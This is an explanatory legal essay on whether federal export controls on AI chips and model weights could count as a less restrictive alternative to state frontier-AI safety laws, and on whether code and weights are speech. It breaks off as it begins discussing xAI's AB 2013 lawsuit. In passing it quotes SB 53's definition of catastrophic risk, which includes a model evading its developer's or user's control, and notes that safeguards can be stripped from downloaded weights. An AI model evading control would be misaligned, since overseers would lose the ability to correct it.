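# Export controls on AI chips and model weights as a less restrictive alternative to domestic AI safety duties

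## The argument and the law it relies on

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech or to force people to speak. When a law burdens speech, judges often consider whether a milder measure would have served the same purpose. If so, they may strike the law down. Lawyers call the milder measure a less restrictive alternative.

Since 2025 California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place safety duties on the companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. A domestic safety duty of this kind might require a developer to publish a safety plan, report a dangerous incident, add safeguards or hold back a dangerous model. The federal government has a different tool, the export control, which forbids or licenses sending goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. It has used export controls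 on the chips that AI runs on and, more briefly, on AI models themselves. A developer that wanted a court to strike down a domestic safety duty could argue that export controls are the less restrictive alternative. Its argument would need five premises:

1. The domestic safety duty burdens speech that the First Amendment protects.
2. The level of scrutiny that applies requires the court to compare the duty with alternatives.
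3. Export controls burden less speech than the duty does.
4. Export controls serve the same interest about as well.
5. Export controls are available to the government that passed the duty.

The argument fails unless all five hold, though a developer may still defeat the law on another ground. For instance, a court could find a disclosure rule too broad because a shorter disclosure would have served the same purpose.

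### Speech and the levels of scrutiny

The First Amendment bars Congress from passing laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and the Fourteenth Amendment extends that limit to the states. Companies can invoke it as well as individuals. A court first decides coverage, meaning whether the First Amendment applies. A special tax on newspapers raises a speech question, for example, while brake standards for trucks do not. Software is harder to classify, and courts first considered it in the 1990s, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* and other cases about encryption code. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI, takes a broad view of coverage. In a suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, it argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

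Once the First Amendment applies, much depends on the level of scrutiny, meaning how closely the court examines the law. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, which single out speech for what it communicates, as a ban on political posters would. Under strict scrutiny, the law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws, which burden speech whatever its message, as a limit on loudspeaker volume does. The interest then need only be important, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

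*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the separate standards for laws that force a company to publish something. Courts start with strict scrutiny, because a law that tells a speaker what to disclose dictates content. If the disclosure counts as commercial speech (roughly, speech tied to a sale), a court may instead apply the form of intermediate scrutiny set out in the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* decision (1980). The government then needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without being more extensive than necessary. The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. It allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures that reasonably relate to a substantial interest and impose no undue burden. Most disclosure laws that courts review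 under *Zauderer* are upheld.

The second premise therefore depends on which standard the developer can persuade the court to apply. Alternatives are central under strict scrutiny and have some relevance under *Central Hudson*. Under *Zauderer*, a court checks whether the disclosure fits its purpose and has little reason to ask whether a quite different policy would have worked.

It is unclear which standard courts would apply to a safety duty. In 2024 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, blocked two California reporting laws under strict scrutiny. One required social media companies to report how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. The other required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, and the court objected that businesses had to "opine on" those risks. A developer would argue that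 a published assessment of catastrophic risk requires the same sort of opinion. California could respond by citing a 2019 decision, which Sokhansanj and Arnold also discuss, in which the Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer* and upheld a city's rule that shops warn customers about cell phone radiation.

Export controls raise a separate speech problem. A prior restraint is a rule that forbids speech, or requires permission for it, before it takes place. A court order against printing a news story is the classic example. Courts distrust prior restraints more than penalties after the fact. An export license is permission in advance, so if the exported item counts as speech, the developer is offering the court a licensing scheme as the less restrictive option. That makes the third premise harder to defend.

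### Chips, weights and access

Developers train AI models on AI chips, specialized processors that do many simple calculations in parallel. Training adjusts the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Some developers let anyone download their weights (open-weight models). Others keep the weights on their own servers (closed-weight models) and sell access, so customers send questions over the internet and receive only the answers.

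An export control can restrict chips, model weights or access to a running model, and the argument depends on which it restricts. A rule against shipping processors to China burdens little speech, if any, but a rule about who may question a model and receive its answers comes much closer to burdening speech.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An Nvidia H100 chip, which performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, would take about 3,200 years to do that many, so only companies with very large clusters of chips qualify. The law places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenues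 above $500 million in the previous year.

The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains these main duties:

- A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from its own internal use of its models.
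- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, or before. For most this covers basics such as intended uses. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played.
- Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months.
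- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.
- No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against employees who raise the alarm about it.

The statute defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. Export controls would have to serve the interest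 in preventing this risk about as well as the domestic duties do, and the definition does not depend on whether the user is in the United States or abroad.

Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own rules, and California can fine it up to $1 million each time it breaks them. The act does not prescribe particular safeguards or set a danger level at which a developer must hold a model back. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the fine, and the penalty clause names only large developers. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what they publish. A free-speech challenge would fare differently against different parts of the act. The public reports are plainly compelled speech. The incident reports go to an agency and are exempt from public records requests, and the duty to follow one's own framework looks more like a regulation of conduct.

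New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the state's official code in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on March 27, 2026. The amended act borrows California's two thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and most of its publication duties, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It drops two of the original act's strongest provisions, a yearly independent audit and a ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

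New York is stricter than California in other respects. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they can build, release or run a frontier model in the state, according to Cooley. The statement covers corporate names, addresses, owners and contacts, so this requirement is closer to a business registration than to a permit to speak, though it somewhat resembles a license.

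### The heavier duties that states have considered

Both laws are much lighter than SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025), the bill would have required developers to assess their models and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audit, and would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) also lists a mandatory "kill switch" and developer liability for catastrophic harms. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to verify their customers' identities and be able to shut down resources used for training, according to an earlier Assembly analysis of the bill itself. Newsom said he shared the bill's aim but objected that it applied stringent standards based on a model's size,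 without enough regard to whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

Legislators also narrowed SB 53, the second attempt. According to a later California Assembly analysis, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. If a state enacted a law like SB 1047, a developer could cite SB 53, a domestic law already in operation, as a milder alternative and would not need to invoke export controls.

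Illinois has since moved back toward stricter rules. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on July 6, 2026, made it the third state with such a law and the first to require a yearly independent audit of large developers' compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (law firm DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California followed on September 9, 2026, with two bills that set criteria for independent AI verification organizations and create a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), both bills regulate the auditors and do not add to what developers must publish.

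### Federal preemption

Congress could make the dispute moot, because a valid federal statute overrides (preempts) conflicting state law. SB 53 includes a clause that yields to federal law wherever the state law is preempted. President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to act.

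In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a House draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026.

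California does not run the country's export-control system, so the fifth premise is a serious obstacle for anyone challenging SB 53. The Senate draft would change the argument, because Congress does have power over exports. A developer challenging a federal duty of care could argue that the government imposing it had export controls as an alternative.

### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes the President to control exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises most of that authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations center on the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled items by their technical characteristics. Its entry for advanced AI chips is based mainly on processing performance.

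A company that wants to export an item looks up its classification, then checks the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Some exports need no license, and others fit a standing exception. For the rest, the company applies to BIS, which consults other departments and may grant the license, attach conditions or refuse. Even an item that isn't on the control list can need a license if the buyer is on the Entity List, a federal register of restricted parties, or if the item would be used for a prohibited purpose such as a weapons program. Willful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. SB 53's civil fines are mild by comparison, though the severity of a penalty is only one part of how much a law burdens speech.

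Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the regulations also cover software, source code and unpublished technical data sent electronically. Under the deemed export rule, if an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the regulations treat that as an export to India. The rule does not apply to permanent residents. It complicates the third premise, because a developer who presents export controls as rules about foreigners overseas has to explain why they can also restrict what colleagues in a California office show each other.

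Under the published exclusion in section 734.7 of the regulations, technology and software that are already public fall outside the controls, with some exceptions. The AI diffusion rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 and abandoned that May, accordingly did not control open-weight models. The exclusion leaves much speech unrestricted, but it also lets a developer remove a model from the controls by publishing it. This weakens the claim that export controls protect the public as well as a domestic duty would.

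BIS can also act against a single company without writing a general rule. It can send an "is informed" letter notifying the company that a particular item, customer or use now requires a license, effective immediately. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual requirement to publish a draft rule and take comments. In June 2026 BIS used a letter to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. Hoefer is concerned that the order relies on powers Congress and BIS built around discrete transfers of an identifiable item. The regulations can deal with someone sending a file abroad, but when a model answers questions in real time, it is unclear whether the export is the weights, the computation or the capability.

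### The lawsuits so far

No developer appears to have sued to block SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. California itself sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). That suit concerns whether the safeguards were adequate, and SB 53 gives developers a wide choice of safeguards.

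The closest thing to a test of the new disclosure laws is xAI's challenge to another California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to post high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, discriminates by viewpoint, destroys trade secrets and is unconstitutionally vague. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He treated the summaries as commercial speech but applied *Central Hudson* rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* standard, because the case was so far from misleading advertising. He thought it too early to decide whether the law required more disclosure than necessary, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

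By July the case was before the Ninth Circuit. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law together, and even intermediate scrutiny would strengthen companies' position when they sue. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organization filed a brief against xAI, expected the courts to lean toward California. But he worried about the cost of such challenges and about repeated requests for preliminary injunctions, which could make the laws stop and start unpredictably.

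Export controls do not figure in the dispute as Transformer or Sokhansanj and Arnold describe it, which makes sense because California defends AB 2013 as a way to give consumers accurate information about the AI products they buy. Restricting exports of chips or weights could not provide that information, so it could not be an alternative to a training-data summary. The comparison is plausible only for a law meant to prevent catastrophes, and the AB 2013 litigation has produced no ruling on it. The Ninth Circuit can settle which standard applies, however. If it holds that AI disclosure laws face strict scrutiny, California would have to defend SB 53 against every plausible alternative a challenger could name.

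## When code and model weights count as speech

A developer who challenges a duty to publish safety reports can easily show that the duty burdens speech, as the first premise requires. This is harder to show for a duty to hold back a dangerous model. If the developer wants to release the weights, the premise holds only if the First Amendment covers weights, and none of the leading appeals court decisions on software dealt with them. Judges would have to reason from four cases about other kinds of code: two about encryption programs, one about software that unlocks DVDs and one about files for printing guns.

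### Bernstein and the Snuffle program

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in a paper full of equations and in two short programs, and later wrote out the programs' steps in English. According to *Bernstein wins, sort of* (Brockmeier, 2003), he asked the State Department in June 1992 whether he could post the source code to an internet discussion group. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license to "export" the code, the paper or the English instructions.

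Bernstein sued in February 1995. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal district court in San Francisco, became the first judge to hold that source code is speech. She saw no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French. She later struck down the State Department's licensing rules and then the Commerce Department rules that replaced them. On May 6, 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her decision 2–1.

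Programmers write source code in a language such as C, which other programmers can read. A computer cannot run it until a program called a compiler has translated it into object code, the ones and zeros that control the machine. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, wrote for the majority that source code is meant for people to read and can express an idea or a method. Bernstein had filed statements from cryptographers and programmers explaining that cryptographers used source code to state a method exactly and to let colleagues test it, much as mathematicians use equations. The government did not seriously dispute these statements. Fletcher concluded that encryption source code was expression "as employed by those in the field of cryptography", and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

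The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without conveying any information to the user. Fletcher answered that source code controls nothing until someone compiles it. She also thought the argument was too broad, writing that computers would soon respond to spoken commands and that the government could not require a license for speech on that ground.

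Her holding was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and the panel took no position on object code because the record contained nothing about its expressive uses.

The other two judges gave more weight to what code does. Judge Myron Bright joined the majority because programmers communicate with one another through source code, but he agreed that its function of controlling computers is not protected. Judge T.G. Nelson dissented. He thought encryption source code was closer to conduct than to speech because it is a tool for building a lockbox around a message. He pointed out that few people can read it and that most who receive it just want to keep their messages secret. Nelson would still have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but he objected to striking them down for everyone.

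### Why the 1999 opinion binds no court

Neither the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's detailed case history, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, nor Bernstein's statement at the end of the case mentions a settlement, although some accounts say the parties reached one. Other accounts say that a rule change made the case moot, but that explains only part of what happened.

On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the appeal before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion. The government relaxed its encryption rules on January 14, 2000, before the rehearing took place. That made the rehearing moot, and in April the court sent the case back to Judge Patel. Bernstein filed a new complaint, arguing that the relaxed rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised that officials would not enforce several of them. Patel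 relied on those promises and ended the case in 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning that he faced no actual threat he could sue over. The ruling did not decide whether the new rules were constitutional. Bernstein could come back if there was a "concrete threat of enforcement", according to his statement, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003).

A withdrawn opinion is not precedent, even in California, and a district judge's rulings do not bind other judges. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that backed the lawsuit, says in *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* that the Ninth Circuit ruled that source code is protected speech. That is correct, but a developer suing over SB 53 could only argue that Fletcher's reasoning is persuasive.

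### Junger, Corley and the question of who is listening

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to demonstrate how computers work. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people nearly always export encryption code to transfer a function, not to communicate ideas. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that ruling in April 2000 and never withdrew its opinion. This supports Junger's later claim, reported in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, that his case was the leading authority on code as speech.

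Judge Cheryl Krause gives the fullest recent analysis of *Junger v. Daley*, which she disagrees with, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). By her account, the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, as programmers do with code. Unlike Fletcher, the Sixth Circuit did not ask how anyone was actually using the code. The possibility of expressive use was enough to bring all source code within the First Amendment. The court addressed the code's function later, by applying intermediate instead of strict scrutiny. It then sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed, so Junger had established only that the First Amendment covered his code.

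*Universal City Studios v. Corley*, decided by the Second Circuit in 2001, concerned a program that broke the encryption on DVDs. The defendant had posted both its source code and its object code online, and a federal copyright law forbade distributing such tools. The court distinguished three audiences that a programmer might address through code:

- *The computer.* Instructions that simply trigger a machine are never speech in the constitutional sense.
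- *The user of the program.* This communication may or may not be speech. It depends partly on whether the program conveys something that engages the user's mind. A user who only has to click a button does not turn a tool into speech.
- *Another programmer.* The court presumed that the First Amendment covers source code and object code alike, since both can convey information that a person can understand.

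The Second Circuit found that the DVD program was speech but upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that Congress had restricted the code for its ability to make a computer unlock a disc, and that this ability was not speech.

### Defense Distributed and the burden of proof

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making guns on 3D printers, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action unless the company stopped publishing the files to the state's residents. In November the legislature made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that could program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The company sued with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group whose members wanted the files. They argued that all computer code is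 protected expression. A district judge dismissed the case in 2023, explained which facts about the code their complaint lacked, and invited them to amend it. They declined and appealed.

On February 12, 2026 a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against them. Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover computer code but that a court cannot assume it does, because code is inherently functional. Whoever claims protection must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. Code with no expressive purpose, use or intent falls outside the First Amendment altogether. To tell the difference, a court looks at five things:

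- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how its writer or user interacts with it in practice
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what
- whether it operates to perform a function, to express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything

Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with music. She argued that nobody uses a score for a purely functional purpose, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She drew on an article by the law professor Orin Kerr, who had observed that robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach someone how to do it. No one thinks this gives robbers a First Amendment defense. She also argued that a law against distributing computer viruses or ransomware is not automatically unconstitutional just because they are written in code.

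The plaintiffs also argued that their files were information and that the Supreme Court protects information. Krause replied that the Court's decisions had depended on other factors, such as whether the state was trying to suppress a viewpoint. She thought the files were closer to aeronautical charts, which also convey information but which courts have treated as products, more like a compass than a book.

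The complaint failed because it was vague. It listed many types of file without saying which ones New Jersey had banned or what any of them expressed. Some were plain text files about federal gun laws, which the New Jersey statute does not cover. The plaintiffs asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but Krause dismissed this as a bare conclusion. The panel therefore never decided whether files for printing guns are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, because the Third Circuit had accepted that code can qualify.

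The company's lawyers, who see the ruling as a retreat, asked the Supreme Court in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) to resolve the conflict with *Junger*. They argue that courts treat threats and incitement as speech and then ask whether the government may punish them. They want courts to handle code in the same order, deciding first whether it counts as speech and then whether its practical effects justify the restriction. Under the Third Circuit's test, a plaintiff with unfamiliar technology may need expert-level detail to get past the first stage. The lawyers add that the test is already spreading, since a federal judge in Florida adopted it two weeks after the decision.

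The Court may have reasons to wait for another case. The petition's first question is a procedural dispute over whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas or New Jersey, and the plaintiffs passed up a chance to supply the facts the lower courts wanted. New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the Court asked it for a response on September 24, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (No. 26-184, 2026). The latest entry is New Jersey's brief opposing review, filed on November 25, 2026. As of early December, the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

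### How the four tests apply to weights

An open-weight release usually contains some source code, which people wrote and can read, and a much larger file of weights, which a training process computed. The source code has a good claim to coverage as speech under all four decisions, so an export rule that restricted training code would raise a speech problem even if a rule limited to weights did not.

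Model weights do not fit neatly into either of Fletcher's categories, source code and object code. Like object code, weights are unreadable to people, but they are data that a program uses rather than instructions that a processor follows. Krause noted that the design files used in 3D printing might not fit the distinction either.

Under Fletcher's approach, a developer would need evidence that people in the field use weights to express ideas. There is some: researchers publish weights so that others can check their results, and some study the weights to work out how a model represents a concept. But Bernstein's witnesses could say that cryptographers preferred to state their ideas in source code, whereas AI researchers state theirs in papers and source code rather than in weights. Scientists who examine weights are often investigating how a model works, not reading ideas that a colleague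 wrote down.

*Junger* is more useful to developers, if a court reads it as covering anything that can communicate ideas about computing. Krause read it broadly in this way, but only as a rule about source code. The musical score is also an awkward comparison for weights, since a trained musician can read a score, but nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights.

The result under *Corley* would depend on who receives the file. When a company loads weights onto its own chips, the recipient is a computer, and the First Amendment does not apply. The developer's claim is strongest when a researcher downloads the weights to study their structure, because that researcher resembles the other programmer in *Corley*. Most people who download weights want to run the model, which puts them in the middle group, where coverage is uncertain. The text they read engages their minds, but the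 developer did not write it and does not know what it will be.

The Third Circuit's factors lead to much the same result, except that the developer would have to plead the facts from the start. A university lab that released a small model alongside a paper on how it worked could probably do that. A company that put a large model online for anyone to use would have more trouble, because it would have to identify what the weights communicate. After the gun case, calling them "technical and scientific information" would not be enough.

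Where a developer sues therefore matters. *Corley* would govern a challenge to New York's RAISE Act in that state's federal courts, but none of the four decisions binds federal judges in California or Illinois. Neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53, however, sets a danger level at which a developer must withhold weights. The question would become urgent if a state passed a bill like SB 1047, or if Congress adopted the Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models.

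### The dispute over coverage

Legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, writing alone and with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, has argued against First Amendment coverage of model weights. EFF and the think tank TechFreedom have argued for it, as did the civil society groups that commented in 2024 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that was then studying open-weight models.

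The case against First Amendment coverage starts from the claim that model weights have no speaker. Nobody composes or reads weights, and developers who release them usually want to give people a working model. On this view, people can learn from weights only as they can learn from any machine by taking it apart. If that were enough to make weights speech, engines would also be speech, and Kerr's bank robber would have a First Amendment defense.

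Supporters of coverage can answer that people can't read a digital music file either, and it is still speech. This is a good reply to the claim that only human-readable files count, but a music file contains a particular song that the musician meant the listener to hear. Weights contain no particular message in that sense, since the same model may write a sonnet for one user and calculate taxes for the next.

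A developer could respond that it does choose what the model will be like, since companies decide what to train on, which values the model should express and which requests it should refuse. Blackman and Flores cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media moderation, where she wrote that an algorithm may simply carry out people's expressive choices. If software that sorts posts can express its owner's views, a model trained to avoid certain opinions might express its developer's views too. xAI's claim that building a model is an "expressive act" is more persuasive in this form.

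Barrett's opinion is less helpful to AI developers than this suggests. She went on to ask whether a human has still made an expressive choice when a platform leaves the decision to an AI model. The argument also applies only to laws that interfere with those choices, such as a rule about which political opinions a developer's model may express. A rule against releasing weights that help people make nerve agents would not interfere with the developer's views.

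Supporters of coverage can point to courts' past mistakes about new media. Blackman and Flores note that the Supreme Court has extended protection to films, the internet and video games, and argue that judges should not deny it to code because they find the technology strange. Those examples are a reason to be cautious about excluding a whole medium. But audiences watched the films and played the games, so the examples don't establish that every file needed to produce expression is itself expression.

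### The people who run the model

Even if a developer expresses nothing by releasing weights, its users may have their own claim, because the First Amendment protects readers as well as writers. Blackman and Flores rely on this protection when they stress that members of the Second Amendment Foundation want to receive the gun files and publish their own. Fletcher made a related point about encryption, which she thought mattered to everyone who wanted to communicate privately, not just a few scientists.

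A novelist or journalist might want to run an open-weight model at home so that no company can read the drafts, change the model or withdraw it. They can't do this without the weights, so a ban on releasing weights could look like a ban on printing presses, which would burden speech even though a press is not itself speech.

Legislatures do regulate the tools of speech, though, and courts usually object only when a law singles out expression. Fletcher herself discussed a Supreme Court example in which a newspaper needs an ordinary building permit for its printing plant. The permit law applies generally and poses little danger of censorship. A state would argue that a limit on dangerous weights is similar, since it would depend on what the model can do and would leave the novelist many other models.

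Users would reply that a general-purpose language model is more like a press than a building, because it mostly produces text. They could also cite Fletcher's statement that having other ways to express an idea does not excuse a prior restraint. But she was discussing a license to publish scientific ideas, so a court would first have to accept that weights are comparable. The users' argument seems strongest against a broad ban on open-weight models and weakest against a rule limited to the few that could help cause a catastrophe. It also weakens as people use models as agents to write code or operate software without reading most of their output.

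An order cutting off a closed-weight model's answers is more likely to raise a First Amendment question than a limit on the weights file, because people read the answers. This applies to both domestic duties and export controls.

### How coverage affects the argument from export controls

Suppose a state bans the release of certain weights, and a developer challenges the ban by proposing a federal export license on the same weights as a less restrictive alternative. If weights are not speech, neither the ban nor the license burdens speech, so the challenge fails unless the developer can rely on its users' rights. If weights are speech, both burden it, and the license is also a prior restraint of the kind that Fletcher's panel struck down. The developer can still argue that the license is less restrictive because it leaves Americans free to share the weights among themselves.

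The developer has a better argument when the duty and the export control apply to different things:

| Domestic duty | If weights are speech | If weights are not speech |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold dangerous weights | The duty burdens speech. So does an export license on weights, but a control on chips burdens little or none. | The duty burdens no speech of the developer's, and the challenge fails at premise 1. |
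| Publish a safety framework or report | The duty burdens speech, and so does an export license on weights. | The duty burdens speech, but an export license on weights does not, which makes premise 3 easier to prove. |

A company that opposes SB 53's publication duties would therefore benefit from a ruling that weights are not speech. If it later faced a ban on releasing a model, it would want the opposite ruling, and the state could quote its earlier brief against it.

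## When a court compares a law with its alternatives

Once a developer has shown that a duty burdens its speech, the court chooses a level of scrutiny, which largely determines how much an alternative matters. One good alternative can defeat a law under strict scrutiny but rarely does under intermediate scrutiny. If the court decides that the law regulates conduct rather than speech, it applies rational basis review, which requires only a reasonable link to a legitimate goal, so export controls would be irrelevant.

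### The test for each kind of duty

A duty to publish a safety framework or a risk assessment is compelled speech, so a court could apply strict scrutiny, the *Central Hudson* test or the lenient *Zauderer* test. *Zauderer* covers only uncontroversial facts, and courts have become quicker to find controversy. Sokhansanj and Arnold trace this to 2018, when the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required notices in crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion is a controversial topic. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical found in fried and baked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

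Researchers also disagree about catastrophic AI risk, so a state that made developers print a warning about mass deaths would have trouble relying on *Zauderer*. SB 53 instead has developers describe their own practices in their own words. The Ninth Circuit suggested in its 2024 social media case that a state may require companies to disclose policies they already have, and much of a frontier framework consists of such policies. The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are more vulnerable because they require developers to judge what might happen.

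California also requires confidential reports, but their confidentiality may not do much to help the state defend them. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit considered reports on risks to children that were also confidential, and it held that the First Amendment still applied because businesses had to write them. Incident reports are easier to defend than risk summaries because they state what happened, such as a theft of a company's model weights. Sokhansanj and Arnold think that disclosures of fact are legally safer than disclosures of opinion.

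A duty to guard weights against theft, or to test a model before release, mostly regulates conduct. A ruling from August 2026 supports this view. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge again refused to block a California law that bars social media companies from showing children algorithmic feeds without their parents' consent. The judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms which predict what users will find interesting are not protected speech. If that is right, securing a server is not speech either. But the companies filed new lawsuits in November against another California law on addictive feeds, according to EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*.

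If the First Amendment covers model weights at all, courts would most likely apply intermediate scrutiny to limits on releasing them. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) defended SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, on this basis in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They argued that the bill would have restricted weights because of what the weights do, and that courts had repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code, which is far more expressive. A licensing scheme might face a stricter test because it would be a prior restraint.

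Limits on a model's outputs are the hardest to classify. Salib and colleagues think outputs generally express the views of neither the developer nor the user. They regard a model as a tool for expression, which gets weaker protection than speech, and again expect intermediate scrutiny. They accept that a court would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government. But a rule against explaining how to make a nerve agent also singles out a subject, so it could count as content-based and face strict scrutiny if outputs are protected as speech. The state would then have to argue that the outputs belong to a category the government may restrict, such as speech integral to a crime.

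Oddly, a court may apply its strictest test to a law that makes a company publish a report and almost no test to one that makes it spend heavily on security. A developer that wants to argue that export controls are a less restrictive alternative should therefore challenge SB 53's publication duties, even though they are among the mildest requirements a state could impose.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

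xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013, California's law on training data, is the case most likely to settle which test courts apply to publication duties. The law requires each developer to publish a summary covering twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

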